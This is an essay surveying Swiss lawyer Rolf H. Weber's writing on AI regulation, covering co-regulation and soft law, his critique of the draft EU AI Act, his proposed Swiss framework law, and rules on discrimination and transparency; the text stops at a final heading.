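# Rolf H. Weber on AI governance, liability, and Swiss and EU regulation

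## From internet law to AI: Weber's theory of how rules should be made

Rolf H. Weber (born 1951) is a Swiss lawyer and emeritus professor at the University of Zurich who writes on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Before that, he spent decades working on media, telecommunications, financial markets and, above all, the internet. He thinks AI needs binding rules, but fewer and more flexible ones than the European Union has written, and that those affected by the rules should help make them. His two main articles on AI, from 2021 and 2022, discuss the EU AI Act as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The final regulation entered into force more than three years after that proposal, so neither article assesses the law as it now stands.

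### Career

legalanthology.ch's *Rolf H. Weber, Editor and Author* follows his career to about 2016. Weber graduated in law from Zurich in 1975, joined the bar in 1978, took his doctorate in 1979 and spent 1980–81 at Harvard Law School as a visiting scholar. He then worked as an attorney and lectured at St. Gallen and Berne. Zurich made him a part-time professor in 1992 and gave him a chair in 1995. Three years later he founded a centre for information and communication law there, and he went on to co-found and direct its successor, the Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law. From 2008 he also helped to steer GigaNet, a network of academics who study internet governance, and EuroDIG, a European forum for debate on the same subject. When he recommends internet governance as a model, then, he is recommending something he has taken part in. He kept up his legal practice as well: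 in the author's note to an essay on legal informatics, Weber signs as emeritus professor of business law, co-head of the Zurich centre and attorney at the firm Bratschi.

Weber's 57-page *Publikationsliste*, the publication list on the university's website (August 2026), shows his path to AI. Its early entries have little to do with computers. His doctoral thesis dealt with the joint ownership of apartment buildings. In 1987 he wrote on the possibilities and limits of self-regulation, for a volume on accounting and auditing recommendations, and he has worked on that question ever since. He took it up in broadcasting and telecommunications, and in the 2002 book *Regulatory Models for the Online World*. Since 2007 he has written regularly on internet governance, the shared management of the internet's infrastructure and standards. In 2009 he began to publish on the Internet of Things, the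 network of everyday objects that collect and exchange data.

Weber came to AI through automated decisions. He wrote on robo-advice (financial advice from software) with Rainer Baisch in 2016, and in 2019 he asked in the magazine *Schweizer Monat* whether machines may make decisions about people. In 2020 he published articles on automated decisions and fundamental rights and on the regulation of algorithms, followed by his two main AI articles. His chapters on AI regulation from 2023 and 2025 appeared in volumes tied to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, so he was still writing for his earlier audience in internet governance. In 2026 he published a monograph of about 245 pages, *Künstliche Intelligenz und rechtliche Normenordnung* ("Artificial intelligence and the legal order of norms").

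Colleagues in international law know Weber for his work on the law of internet governance. Golia and Kunz (2021), introducing a journal issue to which he contributed, call him "an influential voice" in the field. He has been more tentative about AI. In an editorial for an AI issue of the online journal *Jusletter IT*, Weber (2024) described the opinions collected there as an interim step and "not set in stone".

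### Hard law, soft law and co-regulation

Weber applied his theory of rule-making to AI in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* ("AI at the gates", 2021). The theory starts from the standard distinction in international law between hard and soft law. Hard law consists of binding rules made by states, such as treaties and statutes, which courts and authorities can enforce. Soft law consists of guidelines, standards and codes that steer conduct without being legally binding. Weber thinks it is outdated to assume, as lawyers often do, that hard law is better.

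Weber notes that "soft law" has no agreed definition and covers two different things. One is the opinion or recommendation of a public authority, such as the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on EU data protection law. The other is a set of rules that a community writes for itself, and most of his case for soft law concerns this second kind. People who work with a technology know what it does, so their rules meet real needs and can change when the technology changes. Because they negotiated the rules, they are likely to accept them. They also have a reason to keep consulting one another. Community rules can in principle apply anywhere, whereas a statute normally applies only within the state that passed it.

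But he identifies several weaknesses in self-regulation. The public cannot always see private rules, and the group that writes them may leave out people with a stake in them. Those who take part spend time and money on rules that benefit people who contribute nothing, which economists call a free-rider problem. Self-regulation also has less democratic legitimacy than a statute, and someone who breaks a private rule may face no sanction.

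Weber presents these as risks to manage, but some of them have the same cause as the benefits. A small circle of experts can agree quickly because it is small. If every relevant group joins, the rules become more legitimate but take longer to agree on.

Weber argues that hard and soft law have been converging in practice. At one end of his spectrum, hard law is made from the top down and is stable, enforceable and fully legitimate. At the other, soft law is made from the bottom up and is adaptable, but only partly enforceable and partly legitimate. He sees soft law moving towards the hard end, and in 2021 he expected this to continue. The EU's record on AI fits that forecast only loosely, because Weber expected guidelines to become robust while remaining guidelines. An EU expert group issued voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019, and two years later the Commission proposed a binding regulation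 in their place.

Weber prefers co-regulation, which lies between the two ends. Private parties draw up the rules that will govern them, and the state then recognises or supervises those rules. German-speaking lawyers also call this "regulated self-regulation". His precedents come from financial markets, media and the internet, where it has sometimes made sense for a public authority to approve privately written rules.

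Weber draws the line between co-regulation and soft law loosely. In one passage of *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, he credits soft law with letting regulators enter into arrangements of varying scope and precision, and later clarify or change what they expect of those involved. In the conclusion, he credits co-regulation with the same advantage in nearly the same words. If soft law already does this, the state's backing must be what distinguishes co-regulation, so much depends on when the state gives it.

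Weber offers two tests for when government should make rules, and they differ more than he acknowledges. He says that government could confine itself to cases where private actors fail to find a suitable solution, but also that some basic rules should not be left to private actors at all. The state would wait to see what industry produces under the first test, but act at once under the second, however good industry's proposals may be. Weber does not list the basic rules he means. His article opens with the claim that fundamental principles such as non-discrimination, human rights and transparency need strengthening through regulation, which suggests that he would include those.

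### Four questions for any rule-maker

Weber puts four questions to any attempt at regulation:

- Who is entitled to set the rules?
- In whose interest do they set them?
- By which mechanisms?
- For which purposes?

He takes the questions from his own 2009 book *Shaping Internet Governance*, and carries them over to AI unchanged.

Suppose the developer of software that ranks job applicants publishes a code of conduct for its own product. The developer then makes the rules itself, in a document it can withdraw next year. It may sincerely aim to be fair to applicants, but it also wants to sell software to employers, and no applicant had a say in how to balance the two aims. A statute would change who makes the rules and the mechanism used to set them. It would not guarantee a better balance, since companies lobby legislators too.

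Weber judges answers to the four questions by a separate principle, that networks and negotiations should include the whole of society and divide responsibility between public and private actors. It follows that no single party, including the state, should answer all four questions alone.

### The multistakeholder model, and the trouble with treaties

The multistakeholder model, in which governments, companies, civil society and academia all take part in making the rules, is supposed to deliver this. Weber cites the 2005 report of the Working Group on Internet Governance, a body set up under the United Nations, and adds that the model has also been used in climate and sustainability policy. He argues for extending it to AI because AI is more likely to develop in the interest of society as a whole if everyone concerned joins in the negotiations. He bases this argument on his 2016 article "Legal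 foundations of multistakeholder decision-making".

Weber acknowledges that the model can fail, and he draws on the 2016 article and on case studies by Urs Gasser and colleagues at Harvard to name the practical problems. The groups have to match each challenge to the organisation best able to deal with it. Governing bodies have to help produce solutions that are both legitimate and effective. The flow of information needs organising, and the networks need coordinating so that their rules do not conflict. He says that how to do this depends on the setting, which is reasonable but leaves most of the design work for AI undone.

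Weber states briefly that multilateral treaties do not suit a framework for AI and that other mechanisms must play a larger part. His reasons are spread across his work. He finds the view of rights in traditional treaties too narrow for the values that AI puts at stake, and he also objects to the slowness of treaties. In *Foundations of Cybergovernance* (2021), he discusses the UN expert groups on state conduct in cyberspace and doubts that two newly appointed groups will make much progress. He prefers an earlier group's point that existing international law, including the duty to protect human rights, already applies to states' use of information technology.

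Weber therefore wants to get more out of existing international law. His book *Internet Governance at the Point of No Return* (2021) discusses the duty of states to co-operate, due diligence and state responsibility, along with two broader ideas. Global public goods are benefits that all countries share and from which none can easily be excluded. Shared spaces are areas, such as the high seas, that belong to no state. He returns to both ideas in *Integrity in the 'Infinite Space'* (2021), where he looks for a legal basis for the integrity of the internet. Relying on principles that already bind states is attractive because states don't have to sign anything new. But while state responsibility is settled law, "global public goods" began as a term in economics, and it is much less clear what it obliges anyone to do.

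Treaties have also fared better than Weber's remark about them suggested. In 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that works for human rights, concluded a convention on AI. Müller (2022), in *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU*, mentions that her own organisation, the civil society group AlgorithmWatch, had observer status on the committee that did the groundwork. So a treaty process can include stakeholders, even if an observer has less influence than a negotiator. Weber praised that committee's work in 2021, although a binding convention was among the options it put forward. His blanket remark about treaties is therefore stronger than his considered view, which accepts a treaty as one instrument among several.

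### What ethics can do, and when the state must act

There were many ethical principles for AI by 2021, and Weber takes them more seriously than many lawyers do. He argues that an organisation that acts on ethical principles improves its moral standing, which helps it win the trust of users and citizens. The argument comes from his 2016 paper on internet ethics for the Global Commission on Internet Governance. He developed it in an article on socio-ethical values and automated platforms, published in 2019 in a journal issue for the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin, and again in 2020. The article's subtitle refers to a "symbiotic relationship" between values and legal rules, which is a fair description of his position.

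Reputation only works if people can see whether an organisation follows its principles. Weber addresses this by tying trust to accountability, which for him consists of timely information, standards for judging the governing bodies, and sanctions. Ethical guidelines can supply the standards and may encourage a company to publish information, but they cannot supply the sanctions, because a guideline with an enforceable penalty would no longer be voluntary.

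Weber accepts that his theory needs binding law here. He cites a study he calls excellent, in which Council of Europe experts reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI and concluded that such guidelines are useful for influencing public decisions but cannot replace mandatory governance. He still resists the conclusion that regulation should consist entirely of a detailed statute. In his view, short, clear standards of behaviour, partly in soft law, make the effects of AI systems easier to foresee, and people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

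### Does a model for the internet suit AI?

Weber writes that if the "governed", the people who have to obey the rules, take part in making them, the rules will be timelier, closer to the needs of business and more likely to be observed. How far this holds depends a good deal on who those people are. Consulting them makes sense for technical internet standards, because the network operators who must follow a protocol are largely the ones who suffer if it is bad. An operator who ignores the protocol also cuts itself off from everyone else, so the standard needs less outside enforcement.

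With AI, the rules bind developers and the organisations that use their systems, but many of the harms fall on other people. Typical uses, according to Müller, include checking borrowers' credit, estimating an unemployed person's chances of finding work, assessing job applications and forecasting whether a prisoner will reoffend. A lender that uses a skewed credit model is not cut off from anything and may not even lose money. Weber's argument that rules suit the needs of those who write them therefore becomes a reason for worry.

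Müller also points out that the public usually has little information about where such systems are used, by whom and for what. People who do not know that software has scored them will not ask to take part in making the rules. Civil society groups can speak on their behalf, but they have a small fraction of a large developer's staff and money, and the developer also holds most of the technical knowledge.

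Weber writes that soft law and cooperative models must be appropriate and fair "without replicating an asymmetrical private ordering". Private ordering is rule-making by private parties, as when a platform sets the terms on which everyone else may use it. It is asymmetrical when one side dictates the rules and the other can only accept them. Weber therefore does not regard every rule from industry as legitimate soft law, but he makes the point in a single clause and does not explain how to meet this condition. Elsewhere in the same article, he cites the AI principles of Google and Microsoft alongside international guidelines as further texts that include non-discrimination and transparency. A company that writes principles for itself has not negotiated them with anyone, so these texts have a weak claim to acceptance under Weber's own account of why soft law deserves it.

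Weber's work contains the parts of a fuller answer, though he does not put them together. He mentions public support for civil society's interventions, which would narrow the gap in resources a little. Approval by a public authority, as in financial markets, would give someone other than the developer the final decision on a code. Sanctions would give developers a reason not to breach it. All three require the state to be involved from the start. Weber's idea that government can wait until private actors have failed makes sense where failure is visible and hurts the people writing the rules. But when a system wrongly turns down loan applicants, the failure may go unnoticed for years, and it hurts the applicants rather than the developer. If co-regulation is to work for AI, lawmakers must rely mainly on Weber's other test and decide early which basic rules they will not leave to private actors.

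## His criticism of the EU AI Act and his framework law for Switzerland

Weber criticised the European Commission's draft AI Act in two articles. In *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, he went through the draft title by title and judged it as EU law. In *Künstliche Intelligenz: Regulatorische Überlegungen zum „Wie“ und „Was“* ("Artificial intelligence: regulatory thoughts on the 'how' and the 'what'", 2022), he asked what Switzerland should do instead.

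### The draft's levels of risk

The draft sorted AI systems into four levels by their risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. At the highest level, it banned harmful manipulation, whether subliminal or aimed at weaknesses due to age or disability. It also banned public authorities from "social scoring", or rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour, and police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as pursuing serious crimes.

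Most of the draft dealt with the next level, high-risk systems. Some of these were parts of products that already needed an outside safety check, such as medical devices. Others were stand-alone systems in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and asylum. The provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, had to manage its risks, check the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. In most of the eight areas, providers assessed their own compliance. For chatbots and deepfakes, the draft required only that people be told what they were dealing with. For everything else, it only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. The maximum fine was €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

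### Over-regulation and the alternatives

Weber's main complaint is over-regulation. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* that a purely risk-based law is prone to it, "as the length of the proposed AI Regulation clearly shows". In 2022 he put the length at more than 100 pages and made the better argument that so many detailed rules are hard to apply and enforce. He also disliked the choice of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, over a directive, which each state turns into its own law. He accepted that a regulation keeps the rules uniform, but thought member states were losing more and more of their power over civil law.

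Length alone doesn't show over-regulation. Most of the draft's pages would not have applied to a company that runs a simple chatbot. Detail can even lighten the burden, because a company that can look up which records to keep doesn't have to guess what a court will later find adequate. Weber names the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as an example of a different approach, but it is also long, at 88 pages in the EU's Official Journal. To prove his point, he would need to identify duties whose burden outweighs the harm they prevent, or a less burdensome way to get the same protection, and neither article does so.

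Weber says the Commission should have considered three approaches: a rights-based model like the GDPR, a damages-based model, and a cost-benefit analysis that looks for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. He gives them only one sentence, but an example shows how they differ. Suppose software wrongly screens out a job applicant. Under a rights-based law, she could demand an explanation and perhaps a fresh decision. A damages-based law would let the employer use the software but make someone pay for her loss. A cost-benefit analysis would probably require the developer to test the software, because the developer can test it once for all customers.

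None of these three approaches is clearly better than the draft on its own, and they are more convincing as additions to a risk-based law than as replacements for it. Rights and damages help the applicant only if she finds out that software rejected her and can act on it, whereas the draft required checks before anyone used the system. The cost-benefit approach might well have led to much the same rules as the draft, which also put most of the duties on the provider.

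### Room for co-regulation

Weber also objects that the draft AI Act left too little room for co-regulation and self-regulation, citing its codes of conduct as evidence. A company that follows an approved code under the GDPR can use it to help show compliance, but following a code under the draft would not have relieved a provider of its general duties. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the draft's codes were for systems below the high-risk level, which were largely exempt from those duties.

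Weber overlooks the part of the draft that relied most on private rule-making. Müller explains that the Commission could ask standards organisations to write technical standards for high-risk systems, and that providers who followed them would be presumed compliant. Private bodies would thus write rules and the state would give them legal effect, which is close to Weber's own definition of co-regulation.

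Müller considers this one of the draft's faults. She writes that companies dominate the standards bodies and that civil society groups have trouble getting into them, for both formal and practical reasons. If she is right, the draft provided for plenty of co-regulation, but without the broad participation that Weber wants it to have.

### Bans, sectors and the missing rule on discrimination

Weber warns that a ban may remain in force after later technology has reduced the risks that justified it. In 2022 he argued that a ban is justified only where the safety risks are so serious that no precaution could reduce them adequately. He suggested that this might be true of social scoring that controls access to basic services and of mass surveillance by facial recognition.

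His warning makes sense for systems that are dangerous because they fail, since engineers may learn to prevent the failures. It makes less sense for mass surveillance, where technical progress would strengthen the case for the ban, because facial recognition that never made a mistake would track people at a demonstration more effectively.

Müller thinks the bans were too narrow. Police could still have identified demonstrators afterwards from recorded video, and European companies could still have sold live recognition systems to police forces abroad. She also points out that the Commission could add systems to the high-risk list without a new law but could not change the list of bans that way. Regular review of the bans would partly meet both her objection and Weber's, since lawmakers could then add or remove bans.

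Weber also objects to the draft's horizontal approach, which applies one set of rules to every sector. He accepts that this avoids a patchwork of rules, but argues that the health sector does not necessarily need the same ones as the car industry. His best evidence comes from Swiss financial law, which he discusses in a footnote. The Swiss authorities tried to replace separate laws for each kind of financial business with rules for the whole market. They partly succeeded, but had to keep the separate laws on banks, insurers and investment funds.

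The draft was less uniform than this criticism implies. If a product already needed a safety check under its sector's law, the AI requirements became part of that check. The draft also listed stand-alone systems by area of use. But Weber's objection holds for the general requirements, which were the same for all high-risk systems.

Finally, Weber was surprised that the draft did not state a principle of non-discrimination. The Commission partly aimed to improve the enforcement of existing fundamental rights law, so its drafters may have thought that law sufficient. Weber does not. In his first objection he wanted fewer technical requirements, but on discrimination he wanted the law to go further.

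### Müller's criticism: duties without rights

Müller's article appeared alongside Weber's in a 2022 issue of the *Zeitschrift für Europarecht*, a Swiss journal of European law. Her main criticism is that the draft was meant to protect fundamental rights but gave no rights to the people concerned. It put duties on providers and on "users", meaning the companies and authorities that deploy a system, and neither term covered the people whom the system assessed.

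Müller wanted such people to be able to learn about a decision and how the system reached it, complain to a supervisory authority, and go to court alone or as a group. She also wanted them to have a right not to be subject to a system that breaks the rules. She proposed more duties for those who deploy AI, including a compulsory impact assessment, because the same software can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. She doubted that anyone would enforce the law properly, since the Commission expected each member state to need between one and 25 full-time staff. Müller discloses that her employer, AlgorithmWatch, campaigned for the same positions.

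Weber worries that the law demands too much of companies, while Müller worries that it gives too few rights to the people AI affects. Both may be right, because a law can burden a developer heavily and still leave a rejected applicant with no right to invoke. Weber's rights-based alternative would provide some of what Müller wants, but only Müller develops the idea. The final Act partly met her criticism by giving people a right to complain to the authorities and, for many decisions that rely on high-risk systems, a right to an explanation.

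Weber and Müller differ much less over Switzerland. Both doubt that one set of rules can suit everything from factory conveyor belts to welfare benefits, and would rather close gaps in existing law.

### The framework law, step by step

In December 2019, a working group of the Swiss federal administration concluded that Switzerland was in principle well equipped to deal with AI. Weber thinks the European Commission's draft AI Act still put the country under pressure to act. He proposes that lawmakers first identify the problems that need rules, then decide what form the law should take.

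Under Weber's proposal, Swiss lawmakers would first identify the topics to address, of which he lists five: non-discrimination and fairness, transparency and explainability, manipulation, data protection and security, and liability. For each topic, they would check what existing law already covers and choose an instrument for the gaps, such as a ban or a requirement to get approval before sale. A single statute, the "Federal Act on the Adaptation of Federal Law to Developments in Artificial Intelligence", would then make the changes, mostly by amending existing laws. Weber calls this a framework law and compares it to an umbrella. The state would limit itself to this framework and leave some of the detail to soft law.

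| Area of law | Change Weber expects |
|---|---|
| Data protection, personality rights, unfair competition | Amendments that apply to all sectors |
| Health | More precise rules for the sector |
| Liability | A mixture of general and sector rules |
| Discrimination by private parties, IT security | Probably new general laws |

The last row is the exception to his preference for amendments. Rules against discrimination by companies would have to go into many statutes, so a single general law is more practical. For IT security, he also considers relying heavily on private standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization.

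Weber concludes that Switzerland needs little new law on manipulation. He finds the draft AI Act's ban too loosely worded and poorly targeted. Swiss law already protects people's honour and personality and prohibits unfair commercial practices, and he thinks it is flexible enough, though he would consider adding a more specific rule to the unfair competition act. This is too optimistic, because laws on honour protect people from falsehoods spread about them, whereas manipulation harms the person who receives the message. Weber himself writes in the same article that the law is only beginning to address manipulation and disinformation.

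### The model: Switzerland's law on distributed ledgers

Weber takes the method from a recent Swiss statute on distributed ledger technology (DLT). A distributed ledger is a record that many computers keep jointly, and blockchain is the best-known kind. In November 2019 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, said it wanted Switzerland to be a leading location for blockchain companies. Neighbouring Liechtenstein had passed a comprehensive blockchain law, but the Federal Council chose to amend individual statutes only where they had gaps or hindered the technology. Parliament adopted its bill unanimously.

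Weber knows this law well. His publications include a 2021 book on Swiss blockchain law, edited with Hans Kuhn, and a commentary on the provisions for securities that exist as entries in a ledger. In the title of a 2025 article, he calls those provisions a legislative success with few gaps.

Weber notes that the DLT law only had to amend existing acts, whereas AI also needs some new laws. He does not discuss a second difference, in how much opposition each law would face. The DLT law mostly removed obstacles for an industry that wanted legal certainty, so it had few opponents. A law against discrimination by private companies would impose duties on businesses for the benefit of other people. Parliament's unanimous vote for the DLT law is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat AI.

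Weber also uses "framework law" in two senses. The term usually means a law that lays down principles and leaves others to fill in the detail, but he applies it to the DLT law too, which is an amending act that makes exact changes to other statutes. A law of principles leaves room for co-regulation and can stay in place while the technology changes. An amending act is precise, but parliament has to act again whenever a new gap appears. Weber wants both flexibility and targeted amendments, so his proposal would need elements of both kinds of law.

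### Equivalence with the EU, and the Council of Europe's approach

The EU's rules reach Swiss companies whatever Switzerland decides. The draft AI Act applied when someone used an AI system or its output in the EU. Weber therefore wants Swiss standards compatible with the EU's, so that Swiss products keep their access to the EU market.

But he insists that equivalence does not mean identical rules. His precedent is data protection, where the test under Swiss law is whether a foreign country protects personal data adequately, not whether it has the same principles. He also thinks Switzerland should not be too quick to give up the competitive advantage that lighter rules might bring its companies, since many of their customers are outside the EU.

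The analogy with data protection is limited because an equivalent Swiss AI law would not by itself exempt Swiss exporters from the EU's rules. When one country accepts another's data protection as adequate, companies can send data there more easily. An equivalent AI law would spare exporters two conflicting sets of duties, a useful but smaller benefit. Müller adds that many companies will build everything to EU standards anyway, because separate versions for Switzerland would cost too much. The advantage Weber hopes for would then go mainly to companies that don't sell to the EU.

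Weber prefers the approach of the Council of Europe, to which Switzerland belongs. Its expert committee on AI published a feasibility study in December 2020. The study found that existing law covered AI only in part, and it proposed nine principles, from human dignity to the rule of law, each with a list of rights and duties. It then compared several instruments, including a binding framework convention and non-binding guidelines. Weber liked that the committee put these options out for comment and that a framework convention would let each country decide how to carry out shared principles. Switzerland could use that freedom to develop its own model.

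The treaty that followed, the Council of Europe AI Convention of 2024, shows the drawback of this freedom. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each state may apply the treaty's obligations or take other suitable measures. States therefore have the most discretion over private companies, where Weber thinks Swiss discrimination law is inadequate.

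### The position paper from Zurich

Other Swiss academics reached similar conclusions at about the same time. The Digital Society Initiative's *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) came out of a workshop in Balsthal in August 2021, organised by a research network at the University of Zurich. Its sixteen named authors, led by the law professor Florent Thouvenin and the ethicist Markus Christen, do not include Weber.

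The authors reject a general "AI law" and recommend adapting existing laws selectively, with a combination of general and sector-specific rules. They prefer the term "algorithmic systems" because they are concerned with the effect on people, not the technology. Their five main topics are almost the same as Weber's. They also want Switzerland to develop its own position and not simply adopt the EU's or the Council of Europe's.

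Weber's 2022 article cites the Digital Society Initiative paper as "now" also supporting his regulatory approach. That is fair with regard to amending existing laws, but the paper does not make a single umbrella statute part of its regulatory approach, and it says less than he does about involving those affected in making the rules. It also goes further than Weber in supporting early restrictions on a technology. Besides bans, it suggests a moratorium, which would stop a use while researchers study its long-term effects. This would address Weber's worry about permanent bans better than anything he proposes himself.

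These people knew one another. Thouvenin has often published with Weber. Three federal officials who represented Switzerland on the Council of Europe's committee attended the workshop, and one of them, Thomas Schneider, had written a book on internet governance with Weber in 2009. Agreement within such a small circle supports the approach less than agreement among strangers would.

### Swiss and EU policy since 2025

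In November 2023 the Federal Council ordered a survey of possible approaches to AI regulation. The Federal Office of Justice contributed a 184-page legal analysis, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's Convention and adapt Swiss law to it. It wants changes sector by sector where possible, and general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It also plans non-binding measures, such as industry commitments. Switzerland signed the Convention on 27 March 2025, and the government set a deadline of the end of 2026 for a draft law for public comment.

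The Swiss government's decision is close to what Weber recommended in 2022. It also resembles the Digital Society Initiative's paper and Müller's advice, and the government had already used the same method for distributed ledgers, so the resemblance does not show that Weber influenced the decision. Weber also wanted a general law against discrimination by private companies. The government's plans for the draft law include non-discrimination but do not commit it to such a law.

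Both of Weber's articles predate the Convention and the Swiss decision. He has since written about the use of AI in the courts in *Herausforderungen beim Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2024). In 2026 he published his monograph on AI and the law and, with Adrian Bieri, a chapter on Swiss AI regulation.

The EU has postponed the part of its law that Weber thought too dense. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay gives some support to his warning that the rules would be hard to put into practice. But the Commission had proposed it partly because private standards bodies were late with the technical standards for high-risk systems, and Weber had expected rules written with industry to be more timely than rules made by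 the state.

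## Discrimination, transparency and automated decisions

Weber thinks discrimination is probably the central challenge in regulating AI. In his 2022 article, he recommends that Swiss law focus more on preventing harms such as discrimination and manipulation than on compliance with risk-based standards. He wrote this before the revised Swiss Data Protection Act took effect in September 2023.

### Neutral criteria, unequal results

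In law, discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, origin, age or disability, without an objective reason. It is direct if the treatment is based on the characteristic itself, and indirect if it is based on a criterion that looks neutral but disadvantages people who have the characteristic.

Suppose a company's software rejects every job applicant with a career gap of more than two years. Of 100 women who apply, 30 have such a gap, compared with 5 of 100 men. The software does not use applicants' sex, yet it rejects women six times as often. Each of the 30 women sees only her own rejection, and usually only the company has the data to compare the two groups. Weber finds indirect discrimination especially problematic because it may show only in its effects.

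Public authorities face the problem too. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Braun Binder, Burri and colleagues, 2021), a survey of where Swiss law needs to change, describes software that the Austrian employment service used to forecast jobseekers' chances of finding work from past data. One of its models gave women and people with disabilities lower chances. Cleaner data would not remove every such problem because, as Müller points out, a system can also create feedback loops once people use it. For example, if an employment office gives less help to people with low scores, they may stay unemployed longer and so appear to confirm the forecast.

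Weber wants the legal concept of discrimination to be broad enough to include fairness. Braun Binder and colleagues reply, in effect, that only non-discrimination can serve as a legal test, because "fairness" comes mainly from moral philosophy and means something different in computer science. They have the better argument, since a company can check whether its software disadvantages women without good reason, but someone has to define fairness before the company can check for it.

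### A general law, or better use of the old one?

Constitutional guarantees of equality mainly bind the state. In *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, Weber explains that people can generally invoke them against a company only where the legal system also applies them between private parties ("horizontal effect"). Switzerland has some specific rules for companies, including the Gender Equality Act, the Disability Discrimination Act and a criminal provision on discrimination and incitement to hatred. A public employment office that uses software to assess people must therefore respect the constitution's full list of protected characteristics, while a private recruiter using the same software is bound only by those specific rules.

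Weber's proposed general law would close this gap. He also supports an idea from the Council of Europe's AI committee that the right to non-discrimination should include a duty to look for and reduce unjust bias throughout a system's life. This duty might do more good than the prohibition because it applies to the party that has the data.

Braun Binder and colleagues think the courts could develop existing law "organically", without necessarily involving parliament. Article 28 of the Swiss Civil Code lets people go to court over unlawful infringements of their personality, a concept that includes their dignity and reputation. Courts could treat discrimination on a protected ground as such an infringement. The rule would apply to any company or individual, but not to trivial cases, because an infringement has to be reasonably serious. A company could defend itself by showing an objective reason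 for the difference in treatment.

Weber doubts in a footnote that this would be enough, but he gives no reason, and a year earlier he had written that non-discrimination could rest on personality rights. His conclusion is still sound, because courts can only decide the cases that people bring. A rejected applicant would have to pay for a lawsuit based on an unsettled legal theory, about a pattern she probably can't see. Judges would also find it hard to create a general duty to test software before anyone uses it, which a statute could do in a paragraph. But a statute might take years or fail in parliament, and the courts could start now, so it makes sense to pursue both.

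The two sides are also closer than Weber's footnote suggests. Four of the survey's six authors, including Nadja Braun Binder and Florent Thouvenin, signed the Digital Society Initiative's position paper later the same year. That paper says a general equal treatment law could prevent discrimination by private parties, for example in lending and the selection of job applications.

### The burden of proof

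The Digital Society Initiative also wants to make discrimination easier to prove, a question Weber does not address in either of his main articles. Under its proposal, the person would only have to present enough evidence to make discrimination plausible, and the company would then have to prove that it did not base the decision on a protected characteristic. The Initiative argues that software can make this proof easier for an honest company, because one can generally identify the criteria a system used, whereas a human manager's motives are hard to establish.

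As worded, the proposal works much better against direct than indirect discrimination. In the example of the career gap, the company could win the case by proving that its software never used the applicants' sex. To catch indirect discrimination, the law would have to make the company justify the criterion, perhaps by showing that people with long gaps do the job less well. The applicant would also need some initial evidence, and the most useful evidence is a comparison between men and women that only the company can make.

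The authors may also overestimate how easy it is to identify a system's criteria. Braun Binder and colleagues describe medical systems that predict serious illness from patient records without making clear which measurements led to the prediction. For such a system, reversing the burden of proof would make the company bear the consequences of the uncertainty, and the company at least chose to use the system.

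### Better explanations instead of more information

Weber argues in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* that transparency should mean better information, not more of it. People often overlook what companies tell them or fail to understand it, and too much information confuses them. In 2022 he added that an explanation should suit its recipient and the importance of the decision.

Braun Binder and colleagues illustrate this with a medical example. A doctor who uses AI to read a scan needs to know a good deal about the system's limits to judge how reliable the result is, but they think the patient usually needs to know only that AI contributed to the diagnosis. Weber's second criterion would sometimes require more, because a patient deciding on major surgery has good reason to ask how often the system is wrong.

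Weber also distinguishes between two kinds of interpretability. Local interpretability means being able to explain a single decision, such as why the software rejected a job applicant. Global interpretability means being able to explain the general rules the system follows, and Weber connects it with discrimination. A local explanation could tell the applicant that her career gap counted against her, but she would need to know how the system treats all applicants to learn that the same rule excludes far more women than men. A right to an individual explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing the system as a whole.

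Weber reports in his 2022 article that the prevailing view is that a company should disclose an algorithm's basic assumptions, but not the algorithm itself. For details he refers to "Regulierung von Algorithmen in der EU und in der Schweiz" ("Regulation of algorithms in the EU and in Switzerland"), which he wrote with Simon Henseler in 2020. Similarly, a 2019 EU regulation requires online platforms to tell the businesses that sell through them which main factors determine their ranking, why those factors matter and whether payment can improve a ranking, but allows the platforms to keep the algorithm secret.

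In 2021 Weber had asked for more, including "access to the structure of algorithms" and to the data fed into them. He does not explain how this fits with his later position. One solution would be to give the applicant the basic assumptions and let a regulator or court-appointed expert examine the system. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check. It held that the company must give the person an intelligible explanation of how it used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

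Weber also wants to weigh trade secrets against transparency case by case. Citing his 2020 article "Automatisierte Entscheidungen: Perspektive Grundrechte" ("Automated decisions: the perspective of fundamental rights"), he accepts another limit on transparency for predictive policing, in which police use statistics to forecast where and when crimes are likely. If the police had to publish their forecasts in advance, offenders could go elsewhere. That is a good reason to keep next week's forecast secret, but a weaker reason to hide what data the system uses or how often it has been wrong.

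### Labels and public registers

People can only ask for an explanation if they know that a system was involved. Weber therefore presents two possible measures, a duty to label the use of algorithmic systems and a public register of the areas in which the administration uses AI. He takes the register from the Digital Society Initiative, which describes it in more detail. Each entry would include the source of the data, the system's legal basis and purpose, who is responsible for it, how it reaches its results and who helped to develop it. The paper suggests putting the labelling duty in the Data Protection Act.

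The register would help journalists and researchers find systems that deserve a closer look. But it would cover only systems used by the state, where constitutional protection against discrimination is already strongest, and would leave out private ones such as a recruiter's software.

### The rules on automated decisions

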